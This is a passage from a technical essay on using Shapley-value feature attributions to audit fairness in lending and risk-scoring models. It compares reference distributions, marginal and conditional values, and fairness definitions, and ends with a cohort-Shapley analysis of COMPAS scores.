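In the red-car example, the model included race as a correction. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) starts from the opposite case, in which the training data come from people who discriminated.

Loan clerks set an interest rate of β₀ − x₁ − z, where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary, and z is a code for race. The code is positive for White applicants and negative for others, so White applicants get a lower rate at the same salary. The clerks ignore the zip code, x₂, which is higher for wealthy neighborhoods. Race has a correlation of r with zip code and is uncorrelated with salary.

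A model trained on these decisions with every feature reproduces the clerks' rule. If the lender deletes race first, because the law forbids its use, the model becomes

β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂.

The zip code's weight has changed from zero to r. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination and compare it with redlining, in which banks denied loans to racial groups based on where they lived.

If race and zip code are standardized and have correlation r, the average gap in interest rates between the groups shrinks to r² of its original size, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves a quarter of the gap. The people who pay more also change, since a White applicant in a poor neighborhood now pays more than she did under the clerks.

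Their remedy is population averaging, which they call a marginal interventional mixture. The lender trains the full model, including race, then averages its output over the population distribution of race. In the loan example this gives β₀ − x₁ minus a constant, so the zip code's weight returns to zero. They prove that this average preserves the joint influence of the remaining features when influence is measured by changing inputs. For a broad class of models, they prove the same for a measure based on marginal Shapley values.

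The tests all used logistic regression on simulated data. In one simulation, the outcome depended on the protected attribute and two other features. As the correlation between the attribute and one of those features increased from 0 to 1, deleting the attribute gave that feature more and more influence, while population averaging kept the feature's influence near its level in the full model. Averaging also produced a smaller gap between the groups than deletion did.

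In another simulation, the protected attribute had no effect on the outcome, so there was nothing to correct. Some established fairness methods adjusted for it anyway. Those that use the attribute when scoring introduced reverse discrimination, and those that train under a fairness constraint put growing weight on an irrelevant feature because it was correlated with the attribute. Both kinds were less accurate than population averaging.

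The results on real data were less favorable to averaging. On three standard datasets (COMPAS reoffending data, German Credit and Adult Census Income), most competing methods left a smaller gap between the groups. They did so by using the protected attribute or by changing the influence of features correlated with it, and they lost a significant amount of accuracy. Grabowicz and colleagues had also altered the COMPAS data, removing 500 favorable outcomes for African-Americans to make the bias easier to see. Averaging is designed to keep the influence of other features steady, so its success on that measure is less informative than the results on accuracy and group gaps.

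Whether the remedy suits a lender depends on why the remaining features differ between groups. Grabowicz and colleagues accept that a feature may be the product of discrimination, as when an applicant's salary equals her skill plus a premium for being White. If the lender averaged only the loan model, that premium would still affect the interest rate. They recommend correcting the salary before averaging the loan model, and warn that a company could skip the correction, by accident or on purpose, and still present its model as fair.

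The two-step version also repairs the compensating model. It first corrects X by subtracting the part due to the applicant's group and adding back the population average of that part, which gives X − 2(A − ½) = U + 1. Averaging X − 2A over A, with this corrected value in place of X, then gives U + 1 − 1 = U, so the model is counterfactually fair again. But the correction requires the applicant's own A and the equation for X, so the lender again needs a causal model, which the simple average was meant to avoid.

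### What "interventional" SHAP intervenes on

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the causal argument for calling marginal Shapley values "interventional". The argument depends on distinguishing a person's true features from the values fed into the program.

The true features are facts about the applicant, such as her race, college and income, and they may cause one another in any way. The inputs are the fields in the row that the program reads. Normally each input is a copy of the corresponding true feature, but the inputs don't cause one another, since typing a new value into the race field doesn't change the income field. Together the inputs cause the output.

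Now intervene on the inputs in a set S. This cuts the link between those fields and the person's true features and fixes the fields at x_S. The other fields, T, still copy the true features of whoever the row describes, so they keep their ordinary joint distribution. The expected output is therefore

E[output | do(inputs in S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, R_T)],

where R is a random member of the population. This is the marginal value function. Conditional sampling would instead draw R from people who share x_S, which is correct for someone who observes the values in S but not for someone who sets them.

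The argument assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output, so we don't need to know how race, college and income affect one another. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is the right one in principle. Lundberg and Lee had offered it as an approximation to the conditional version, and other researchers were trying to improve SHAP by making that approximation more accurate. If Janzing and colleagues are right, those changes move SHAP away from the correct answer.

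Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, taking a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the true attribution. Marginal Shapley values came closer to it than conditional ones, on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. However, for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments illustrate their definition more than they test it. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for risk management, because marginal sampling evaluates a model on combinations of features that never occur.

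The argument seems right to us only as an account of how a program responds to its inputs. It explicitly leaves out causal relations in the world outside the computer, which are what counterfactual fairness is about. Suppose we set A to the same value for everyone and compute the compensating model's average score. If we intervene only on the model's input, X keeps its population average of 1, and the average score is 1 when A = 0 and −1 when A = 1. If we intervene on the people themselves, X averages 0 when A = 0 and 2 when A = 1, and the average score is 0 both times. The effect of A on the average score is therefore −2 under the first intervention and 0 under the second.

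Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when a change to an input does reveal something about the world. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if someone raises the sales figure, but selling ice cream drowns nobody. They prove that, on average over the data, changing an input alters the prediction if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that the model fits the data perfectly, no relevant variable is unobserved and no feature is an effect of the outcome. (They also assume that the data show every dependence the causal graph implies.)

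Even then, the result covers only direct causes, so it would miss an effect of race that runs through college. Unobserved variables are also common. One exception that Cheng and colleagues list is a feature that causes a proxy for an unobserved cause. Race is such a feature in the red-car example, because it affects car color, and color is a proxy for aggressive driving. Changing the race input alters the prediction even though race has no effect on accidents. Cheng and colleagues show that a simple check can detect this kind of error, because race and accidents are statistically independent.

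### One word for two interventions

Researchers disagree about which intervention "interventional" refers to. Kumar and colleagues use the word for the marginal value function, as does most software. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves it for that use because others had already coined it for explanations of the algorithm. The paper calls its own attributions "causal" because they account for how features affect one another in the real world.

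*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) does the reverse, using "Interventional Shapley" to mean the expected output under do(X_S = x_S) for whatever causal structure the features have. The marginal version is then the special case in which the inputs don't influence one another. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) avoids some of the confusion by restating the argument of Janzing and colleagues with two separate graphs, one for how the real outcome arises and one for the model's prediction.

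A reader may mistake an audit's "interventional" attribution for race for what would happen if applicants' race were different. Sarpong and Commey describe the interventional version as the natural choice for causal reasoning, but on the implicit assumption that each feature can change independently of the others. That assumption is false for race whenever race affects another input. A reader can usually tell which intervention an audit used by checking whether the auditor needed a causal graph. If not, the intervention was on the inputs.

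## Which fairness definition does each reference distribution test?

The efficiency axiom is what connects a reference distribution to a definition of fairness. When we compare a person x with a single reference row r, v(N) is the model's output for x and v(∅) is its output for r, so the attributions add up to

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(r).

Merrick and Taly state that the Shapley values for an input x, computed against a single reference r, sum to f(x) − f(r). With a distribution of references, they sum to f(x) − E[f(R)], where E[f(R)] is the average prediction over the references. Fairness definitions also compare predictions, either a person's score with the score she would have had in a counterfactual world, or one group's scores with another's. An auditor can therefore use the counterfactuals or the other group as references and check whether the total is zero.

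That check doesn't require Shapley values, because running the model on both rows and subtracting the outputs gives the same total. The Shapley values add a breakdown of the difference by input.

The three models of the running example are linear, so a feature's attribution is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average value among the references. These are the attributions to (A, X) for the applicant with A = 1 and X = 3:

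| Reference | Rows (A, X) | Blind: X | Direct: A + X | Compensating: X − 2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped copy | (0, 3) | (0, 0), sum 0 | (1, 0), sum 1 | (−2, 0), sum −2 |
| Counterfactual twin | (0, 1) | (0, 2), sum 2 | (1, 2), sum 3 | (−2, 2), sum 0 |
| Opposite group | (0, −1) and (0, 1) | (0, 3), sum 3 | (1, 3), sum 4 | (−2, 3), sum 1 |
| Whole population | all four kinds of applicant | (0, 2), sum 2 | (0.5, 2), sum 2.5 | (−1, 2), sum 1 |

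### Flipped copy: direct use of the attribute

A flipped copy has the other value of A and matches the applicant on everything else. When we mix her row with the copy's, the result depends only on which of them supplies A. Adding A to a set of known features therefore always changes the output by the same amount, and adding any other feature changes nothing. A receives the whole of

f(a, x) − f(a′, x),

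where a is her actual value of A, a′ is the other value, and x now stands for her remaining features. Every other feature receives zero. This is the direct effect of A at her own feature values, and the result holds for any model, however nonlinear.

If the direct effect is zero for everyone, the model doesn't respond to A on any row in the data. This is fairness through unawareness, judged by the model's behavior rather than its inputs, so a model that receives A but ignores it passes. It also fits the account of direct discrimination in *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023), where a credit system that assigns no contribution to gender itself does not discriminate directly but may still discriminate indirectly through income.

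In *FairSHAP*, Zhu, Bian and You (2025) call the absolute value of the same gap discriminative risk and treat it as a measure of individual fairness. Their method attributes this risk rather than the prediction. It compares each person with a similar member of the other group, and the attributions add up to the person's discriminative risk minus the match's. In each of our three models, the discriminative risk is the same for every applicant (0, 1 and 2 respectively), so every attribution would be zero, even for the compensating model. A large attribution means that something about this person makes the model more sensitive to her A than to her match's. Zhu and colleagues use these values to decide which entries in the training data to replace before training a new model, rather than to audit the old one.

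### Counterfactual twin: counterfactual fairness

A counterfactual twin also has the other value of A, but A's descendants take the values that the causal model implies for this person. The attributions against the twin add up to f(x) − f(twin), the total effect of A on the person's score. For the applicant in the table, the three models' sums are 2, 3 and 0. Only the compensating model, whose sum is 0, is counterfactually fair.

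This match is exact for any model that is a function of A and X. On the left side of the definition from Kusner and colleagues, A keeps its actual value, so the prediction is f(a, x) with certainty. The right side has to have the same distribution, so it must also equal f(a, x) with certainty. That happens only if every twin compatible with her data gets the same score as she does, which means that the attributions against each of those twins sum to zero. The model is counterfactually fair if and only if this is true for every person. (If A has more than two possible values, each person needs twins for all the others.)

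The test uses the sum of the attributions, and A's own attribution can be badly misleading. With the twin as the reference, A's attribution is 0 in the blind model, 1 in the direct model and −2 in the compensating model. An auditor who looked only at those numbers would repeat the "all else constant" misreading, wrongly clearing the blind model and wrongly reporting the compensating one. He would be right to report the direct model, but would find only 1 point of the 3-point difference from the twin.

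The other entries show where the effect of A enters the model. Features that A doesn't affect have the same value in the twin and receive a Shapley value of zero, so the total is divided among A and its descendants. If race affected a lender's scores mainly through the default rate at an applicant's college, most of the total would usually go to that feature, and the lender would know to investigate it.

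The entries are harder to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose the model outputs A × X, the applicant has A = 1 and X = 3, and her twin has A = 0 and X = 1. The applicant scores 3 and the twin scores 0. Starting from the twin's inputs, if we change A first, the output rises by 1, from 0 × 1 to 1 × 1. If we change X first and then A, the change in A raises the output by 3, from 0 × 3 to 1 × 3. A's attribution is the average of these two rises, 2, and X gets the remaining 1. For any model with only these two inputs, A's attribution against the twin is the average of two direct effects, one at the twin's X and one at the applicant's.

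Causal researchers usually pick one of the two. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) both define the direct effect with the other features at the values they would have under the baseline value of A. With group 0 as the baseline, that gives 1 here, whereas the flipped copy gives 3. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) objects that the standard Shapley rule splits an interaction equally between the features involved, and proposes a division that depends on how the model behaves between the two points. The sum is 3 under any rule that satisfies efficiency.

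### One person with several twins

In the running example, A and X determine U, so each applicant has exactly one twin. Usually the data don't fully determine a person's background variables, so the person has several twins.

Suppose a town sends every child in group 1 to the same average school (X = 0). It sends children in group 0 to a good school (X = 1) or a bad one (X = −1) with equal probability, depending on their street. The lender doesn't know the street, so an applicant from group 1 has two equally likely twins, one from each school. Her score under the blind model is 0, and the attributions sum to −1 against one twin and 1 against the other. These sums average to zero, but the model is not counterfactually fair, because her score would have been different in group 0 whichever school she attended.

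A zero average over twins is therefore necessary for counterfactual fairness but not sufficient. Shapley software averages over whatever background dataset it receives, so an auditor who supplies all the twins at once would see a total of zero for this applicant. To test counterfactual fairness, the auditor has to compute the sum for each twin separately or average the squared sums, since that average is zero only if every sum is.

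The same kind of cancellation can happen between people. Under the alternative equation for the running example, X equals U in group 0 and 2 − U in group 1. The applicant with X = 3 then has a twin with X = −1, and the compensating model's attributions are −2 to A and 4 to X, which sum to 2. The applicant with A = 1 and X = 1 has a twin with the same X, so the attributions are −2 and 0, which sum to −2. The sums average to zero over group 1.

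*Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) calls a predictor "population fair" if the distribution of its predictions over everyone is the same whichever value an intervention gives to A. The compensating model still meets this condition, since its scores are −1 and 1 in equal numbers either way. The paper defines strong counterfactual fairness as requiring each person's prediction to be identical under every value of A, which is the condition the sums check directly.

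The strong and ordinary versions are equivalent for a model that is a function of A and X, but they can differ if the model adds random noise to its scores. A lender that decided every application by a coin toss would meet the ordinary definition, but if it tossed a separate coin in each world, an applicant and her twin could get different results. Kusner and colleagues consider the strong version in their supplement but prefer the ordinary one, partly because it is unclear whether independent noise is unfair to anyone.

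The closest published result to this match is in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, where Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) try to explain why the number of ads matched to each search query rose or fell on a particular day. They prove that their attributions sum to the counterfactual change in the metric, with the background variables held fixed. They do not discuss fairness, but a twin is the same idea applied to a person.

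### Path-specific twin: effects that an auditor accepts

Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of A as unfair. Chiappa and Gillam argue that this is often too strict. In the Berkeley case, for example, they regard the effect of sex through choice of department as fair. Under their definition, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had A differed only along the unfair paths.

We can turn this into a reference by changing only what the forbidden paths change. Suppose a university scores applicants on sex (A), school grades (M) and a numerical code for their chosen field (L). Biased marking adds 2 to the grades of group 1. Members of group 1 also tend to prefer fields with higher codes, and so do people with better grades:

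M = 2A + U_M and L = A + M + U_L.

The score is A + M + L. An applicant with A = 1, M = 3 and L = 4 scores 8, and abduction gives U_M = 1 and U_L = 0.

Her ordinary twin has A = 0, M = 1 and L = 1, with a score of 2, so the total effect is 6. Suppose the auditor accepts the effect of sex on choice of field, but not the effect through biased marking or the direct use of sex in the score. The path-specific twin also has A = 0 and M = 1. Her L is 2, because it keeps the 1 point from her preference but loses the 2 points from her inflated grades. Her score is 3, and the attributions to A, M and L are 1, 2 and 2, which sum to 5, the effect along the forbidden paths.

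Chiappa and Gillam correct an applicant's features in the same way, but they use the corrected features to make the decision, not to compute Shapley values. They would give her the reference's score of 3. The path-dependent definition in the supplement by Kusner and colleagues gives a different answer. It holds fixed only the features that lie on no forbidden path, and L lies on one (from sex through grades to field). L would therefore fall all the way to 1, and the applicant's accepted preference would count against the university after all. An auditor who exempts some paths has to specify which of these rules applies.

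The flipped copy is the special case in which the only forbidden path is the direct one from A to the score, so every other feature keeps its actual value. For Berkeley, that means comparing a woman with a man who has the same record and applied to the same department. Regoli and colleagues mention casting an actor for a male role as a case where direct use of gender may be legitimate. By contrast with the flipped copy, an auditor who allowed only the direct path would keep A as it is and change only its descendants. For the applicant in the running example, the reference would be (1, 1), and the attributions would be 0 for A and 2 for X in all three models.

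### Opposite-group reference: demographic parity

Apart from the population in the table, the references so far are hypothetical versions of the applicant. An opposite-group reference uses real people from the other group, so it needs no causal model, but it compares the applicant with different people.

For one applicant, the attributions sum to her score minus the other group's average score. This is not a test of fairness. The compensating model gives the applicant a sum of 1, although it treats her exactly as it would have in group 0. To see where the 1 comes from, we can put her twin between her and a real person r from the other group:

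f(x) − f(r) = [f(x) − f(twin)] + [f(twin) − f(r)].

The first bracket is the total effect of A. The second exists because the applicant and r have different background variables. It averages 1 for this applicant, whose U is above average. Sharma and colleagues split the change in their advertising metric the same way, and recommend comparing days with similar background conditions to keep the second bracket small.

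The auditor can instead average the attributions over everyone in group 1. The sum is then

E[f | A = 1] − E[f | A = 0],

the gap between the groups' mean predictions. In the running example, the averaged attributions are (0, 2), (1, 2) and (−2, 2), with sums of 2, 3 and 0. They equal the applicant's attributions against her twin, but only because the models are linear, A raises everyone's X by the same amount, and A is independent of U.

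A and U are often not independent. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* describes how a gap between groups can have direct, indirect and spurious components, and the spurious component is not an effect of A. Suppose A and U share a common cause, so that U is 1 for three quarters of group 1 but only one quarter of group 0. The compensating model still outputs U, so every person still has the same score as her twin and the model is counterfactually fair. But the group averages are now 0.5 and −0.5, so the model violates demographic parity and the opposite-group attributions sum to 1.

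Demographic parity also requires the whole distribution of predictions to match across groups, not just the mean. For a yes-or-no decision coded as 1 and 0, equal means are enough, because the mean is the acceptance rate. For a continuous score, the auditor can repeat the calculation on the decision "score above t" for every threshold t, and parity holds exactly when all the sums are zero.

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for SHAP, the most widely known Shapley software, calculates the same gap in mean predictions in a different way. It computes each person's attributions against a sample of the whole population, averages them within each group, and subtracts one group's averages from the other's. The population's average score cancels in the subtraction, so the differences add up to the gap.

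The two routes agree for each feature separately, for any model. If we swap a person with her reference, every attribution changes sign, because the same mixed rows appear in the opposite order. Comparisons between members of the same group therefore cancel out on average. Let Φ be a feature's average attribution when we compare members of group 1 with members of group 0, and let p be group 1's share of the population. Group 1's average attribution against the whole population is (1 − p)Φ and group 0's is −pΦ, so the difference is Φ. The agreement is only approximate when the background is a sample, such as the 100 rows in the tutorial. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) describes a third method, which builds the group comparison into the value function and gives the same numbers with the opposite sign.

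In one of the SHAP tutorial's simulations, men and women are equally likely to default, but women's reported income is too low by a random amount of up to $30,000. A model trained on these data predicts a higher risk for women, and the attributions correctly assign the gap to reported income. The tutorial acknowledges that the attributions would look the same if women really did earn less, so the lender can't use them to decide whether to fix the data or reconsider the model.

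*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticizes checking whether each feature's average attribution is equal across groups, because equality is neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity. The compensating model shows that it isn't necessary, because its two features have averaged entries of −2 and 2, yet both groups have exactly the same distribution of scores.

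### Matched opposite-group reference: conditional parity

Some differences between groups may be defensible as a business necessity. Regoli and colleagues explain that if a lender may legitimately use income, the natural requirement is equal acceptance rates for men and women with the same income, which is called conditional demographic parity.

The corresponding references are members of the other group who share the applicant's values for the permitted variables. Write Z for those variables. Averaged over the people in group 1 with Z = z, the attributions sum to

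E[f | A = 1, Z = z] − E[f | A = 0, Z = z].

Conditional parity requires this gap to be zero at every value z of the permitted variables, with the same qualification about means and distributions as before. The permitted variables have Shapley values of zero because the person and her references match on them, so the Shapley values of the remaining features add up to the whole gap.

In the running example, suppose X is permitted. Both groups include applicants with X = 1, so a member of group 1 with that value is matched to (0, 1). The attribution to A is 0 for the blind model, 1 for the direct model and −2 for the compensating model. The blind model therefore satisfies conditional parity and the compensating model does not. Their results for counterfactual fairness were the reverse. Our usual applicant, with X = 3, has no match in group 0, so the audit gives no result for her.

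The match (0, 1) is also the flipped copy of (1, 1), because matching on every feature except A selects a real person with the same features as the flipped copy. Regoli and colleagues observe that the more finely we condition, the more we concentrate on direct effects, and matching this way is the limiting case.

Studies sometimes describe such matches as counterfactual. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* pairs people with their nearest neighbor in another group on merit-related features, and presents this as counterfactual reasoning that needs no causal graph. If A affected those features, the applicant's counterfactual twin might have had different ones, but the match keeps them as they are. Comparing the two predictions would therefore test conditional parity on those features.

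An auditor can also match on the actual outcome. If the references are members of the other group who also repaid their loans, the averaged sum is the gap between the two groups' mean predictions among people who repaid. For yes-or-no decisions, a gap of zero is equality of opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates among people with the good outcome. Requiring equal acceptance rates among defaulters too gives what Regoli and colleagues call separation.

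Their fourth criterion, sufficiency, requires people with the same score to have the same distribution of outcomes in each group. It doesn't fit this scheme because matching on the score would make f(x) − f(r) zero for every model, fair or not. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) covers more criteria by treating the groups as the players. The value function can then be any rate an auditor can calculate for a group, including the share of accepted applicants who repay. With two groups, the difference between their Shapley values is v({1}) − v({0}), the gap in that rate.

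### Whole population: none of these definitions

Most software compares a person with a sample of the whole population by default. The attributions then sum to f(x) − E[f], the difference between her score and the average. The sum is zero for everyone only if the model gives everyone the same score, which no useful model does. For our applicant, the compensating model's attributions sum to 1 only because her U is high.

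A's entry does contain some information about direct use, because it equals her attribution for A against the opposite group multiplied by that group's share of the population. In the running example that share is one half, so the entries of 0, 1 and −2 become 0, 0.5 and −1. Conditional and causal Shapley values also start from the population average, so they divide the same total differently.

Comparing a rejected applicant with the similar accepted applicants that Albini and colleagues call counterfactuals doesn't test fairness either. Their scores are always on opposite sides of the threshold, so the Shapley values never sum to zero, whether or not the model uses race or sex.

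### The matches side by side

The match with demographic parity is established in the literature, since SHAP and Begley and colleagues both state that group differences in attributions add up to the gap in mean predictions. Begley and colleagues also extend their method to conditional parity. Zhu and colleagues name the direct-effect gap, but we derived from the value function that it appears as A's attribution. We also derived the matches for the twin and the path-specific twin, using the efficiency axiom and the definitions by Kusner and colleagues and by Chiappa and Gillam.

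| Reference | Question | Fairness definition, if the sum is zero | Required knowledge | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped copy | Does the model use A directly in scoring her? | Fairness through unawareness, for every person | The model and her row, including A | Derived; the gap itself is an established measure |
| Counterfactual twin | Would her score have been different had A been different? | Counterfactual fairness, for every person and every compatible twin | A structural causal model | Derived |
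| Path-specific twin | Would it have been different because of the forbidden paths? | Path-specific counterfactual fairness, for every person and every compatible twin | A structural causal model and a judgement about each path | Derived |
| Opposite group, averaged over one group | Do the groups receive different scores on average? | Demographic parity, in means | Rows and group labels for both groups | Literature; the agreement between methods is derived |
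| Opposite group, matched on permitted variables and averaged | Do they differ among people with the same permitted variables? | Conditional demographic parity, in means, at every value | The same, plus a list of permitted variables and enough matches | Literature for the general method; derived for matched references |
| Whole population | Why is her score above or below average? | None | A sample of the population | Literature |

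## Should an attribute the model never receives get any credit?

A's attribution in the blind model was 0 against every reference in the previous section, although belonging to group 1 raises a person's score by 2.

Conditional Shapley values, which fill in the absent features from people who share the known ones, can give some credit to a feature the model ignores, as they did for lifting ability in the men-only hiring model. Some researchers consider such credit a mistake. Others think an audit for discrimination needs it, because a lender can discriminate by race without giving race to the model.

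### The case for zero

Janzing and colleagues use an example much like the hiring model to argue that a nonzero conditional attribution is not evidence that a model depends on a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi apply this to fairness. If a feature must not influence a model, and doesn't, it may still get a large conditional attribution, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression used only 3 of 10 available features, but the conditional method gave nonzero attributions to the other 7.

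In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared marginal and conditional Shapley values. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict loan default, then ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value. Working down each list, they replaced up to ten features with their averages and recorded the change in the model's log odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). They counted a ranking as better if following it made the log odds fall faster.

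Replacing features in the order of the marginal ranking lowered the log odds far more than using the conditional ranking. The conditional ranking gives some credit to features that are merely correlated with the ones the model relies on, and replacing those features has little effect on the log odds.

This test favors marginal values by design, and no other ranking could have won. The log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature moves to its average. The result is still useful to an applicant who wants to know which entries to change, but an auditor has a different problem, since nobody is proposing to change the applicant's race.

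Chen and colleagues think that whether an unused attribute should get zero credit depends on the application. They think attributions should be "true to the model" in lending, but "true to the data" when the model is only a tool for studying something else. To illustrate the second case, they took gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also gave credit to genes the model didn't use.

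They also predicted death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, conditional Shapley values gave it credit and the other features' credit shrank. They point out that this approach could expose a model that depends implicitly on a sensitive feature its developers left out, although a simple check of correlations might also find the proxies.

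### The case for credit

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, consider Shapley values as a tool for auditing fairness. An audit that works by changing a model's inputs must give zero credit to any variable the model does not use, so it would find no influence of race in any model that excludes race. This amounts to fairness through unawareness, and it would clear a bank that redlined by choosing zip codes for what they reveal about race.

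In *Variable importance without impossible data*, which supersedes the earlier paper, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) accept that giving credit to unused variables is controversial. For instance, it would be bad advice to tell a loan applicant to change a variable the model doesn't use. But they consider it essential for a fairness audit to allow for the possibility that an unused variable matters.

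Cohort Shapley is the conditional version of Shapley values, with the actual data as the distribution. We start with the average prediction for everyone and reveal one person's features one at a time. After each feature, we drop everyone who doesn't share it and see how far the average moves. The people who remain at each step are the cohort.

The method never scores an invented person, so it needs only a list of predictions. For continuous features, someone has to decide which values count as similar, but Mase and colleagues argue that people can at least inspect and dispute that choice.

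In one of their examples, a model outputs x₁ − 2x₂ and ignores a third feature, x₃. All three features are binary. If all eight combinations are equally common, a person with three zeros gets an attribution of 0 for x₃. If the combination (1, 1, 0) never occurs and the other seven are equally common, her attribution for x₃ becomes 2/63. The attribution changes, even though the model is the same, because x₃ = 0 now carries some information about the other two features.

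Both sides agree that an irrelevant feature should get zero, and they disagree about what "irrelevant" means. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings:

- A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it.
- It is statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the output.
- It is causally irrelevant if intervening on it leaves the distribution of the output unchanged.

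Janzing and colleagues want zero for a functionally irrelevant feature, whereas Mase and colleagues want credit for any feature that carries information about the prediction. In the blind model, A is functionally irrelevant but statistically relevant. Raskutti and colleagues match demographic parity to statistical irrelevance and counterfactual fairness to causal irrelevance, so neither side of this dispute is testing counterfactual fairness. (Their formula for counterfactual fairness compares whole populations under an intervention, which is the weaker condition that Kusner and colleagues rejected.)

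### What each choice costs

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. With d features, exact conditional values require 2ᵈ distributions, one for each set of known features. Nobody knows these distributions, so the analyst has to model how the features are related as well as explain the lender's model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tabular data to estimate the conditional values. It describes the conditional version as standard, although Janzing and colleagues called it conceptually wrong in 2019.

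Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst includes. Because features the model doesn't use can get credit, there is no obvious place to stop adding them, and each addition can change the credit of the others. Kumar and colleagues warn that if a non-sensitive feature perfectly matches a sensitive one, two audits of the same model can give different results depending on whether they include both.

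Marginal values avoid these problems, but computing them requires running the model on rows unlike any in its training data. Suppose a model receives X₁, X₂ and their product X₃. Marginal sampling combines one person's X₁ and X₂ with another person's X₃, so X₃ is almost never the product of X₁ and X₂. The model was not fitted to such rows, yet its output on them affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-authors, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on realistic rows but not on the artificial rows that KernelSHAP generates.

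An auditor also has to check what the software calculates. Kumar and colleagues class one version of TreeSHAP, a fast method for models made of decision trees, as conditional. This version estimates the conditional averages from the trees, which contain no information about variables outside the model, so it would give race zero credit in any tree model that excludes race, including one that redlines.

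Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that no distribution is better in general and that each is "the right answer to a different question". He recommends marginal values for explaining the model, where the aim is to find out what it has learned and impossible rows may not matter. For explaining the system, where features keep their real-world relationships, he recommends conditional values if the causal relationships are unknown, and values that use an intervention in a causal model if they are known.

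Watson then audited COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is proprietary, so he trained a substitute model to reproduce its scores for violent reoffending, with race as an input. He looked at the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, 94 percent of whom were African American, compared with 60 percent in the whole dataset. The causal version gave race more credit than the marginal one, which detects only direct effects. Watson still preferred the marginal version because he assumed that auditors work at the level of the model.

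That assumption suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race directly. But race is not an input to the real COMPAS, so the marginal values for race would be zero for every defendant, whatever their scores. Watson got nonzero values only because he included race as an input to the substitute model. An auditor who suspects redlining is asking how race relates to the model's inputs, which Watson's scheme treats as a question about the system.

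### Race in the COMPAS scores

Mase and colleagues tested cohort Shapley on the real COMPAS scores, which ProPublica had collected for defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Neither its journalists nor later researchers had access to the algorithm. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that without such access, an analyst cannot obtain attributions that are true to the model and can work only from the data and the predictions.

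Mase and colleagues studied 5,278 Black and White defendants and recorded five features for each: race, gender, age (in three bands), number of prior arrests (in five bands), and whether the charge was a felony. They coded COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, as 1 (predicted to reoffend) if they were 5 or more and as 0 otherwise. They then compared each defendant with those who shared whichever features had been revealed so far.

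| Feature | Mean impact, Black defendants | Mean impact, White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.067 | −0.101 |
| Prior arrests | 0.016 | −0.024 |
| Age | 0.012 | −0.018 |
| Felony charge | 0.003 | −0.004 |
| Gender | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Sum | 0.098 | −0.148 |

The impact of race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White defendant. It was larger among men (0.072 and −0.112) than among women (0.045 and −0.065).

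By the efficiency axiom, each column sums to that group's mean prediction minus the overall mean. The share of defendants COMPAS predicted would reoffend was therefore about 25 percentage points higher among Black defendants than among White defendants, and the credit for race accounts for about 17 of those points.

Some of this credit is only the raw gap between the groups. Race comes first in one fifth of the orders, and in those its impact is the whole difference between the group's mean and the overall mean. Without those orders, the average impact is still about 0.06 for Black defendants and −0.09 for White defendants, so race carries information about the prediction even among people who already match on at least one other recorded feature.

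However, the calculation compares different people rather than changing anyone's race. The developers of COMPAS trained it on more features than the Broward County data contain, so Black and White defendants in the same cohort may differ in ways that COMPAS measured but the dataset does not record. Mase and colleagues warn that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects. They say their method does not address whether a defendant would have received a different prediction if his race had been different, and they draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair.

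They also applied the method to whether police actually arrested the defendant for another crime within two years, instead of to the prediction. The mean impact of race was 0.032 for Black defendants and −0.048 for White defendants, a little under half of its impact on the COMPAS predictions. These figures involve no algorithm, so the method would give race this much credit even for a program that predicted every rearrest correctly.

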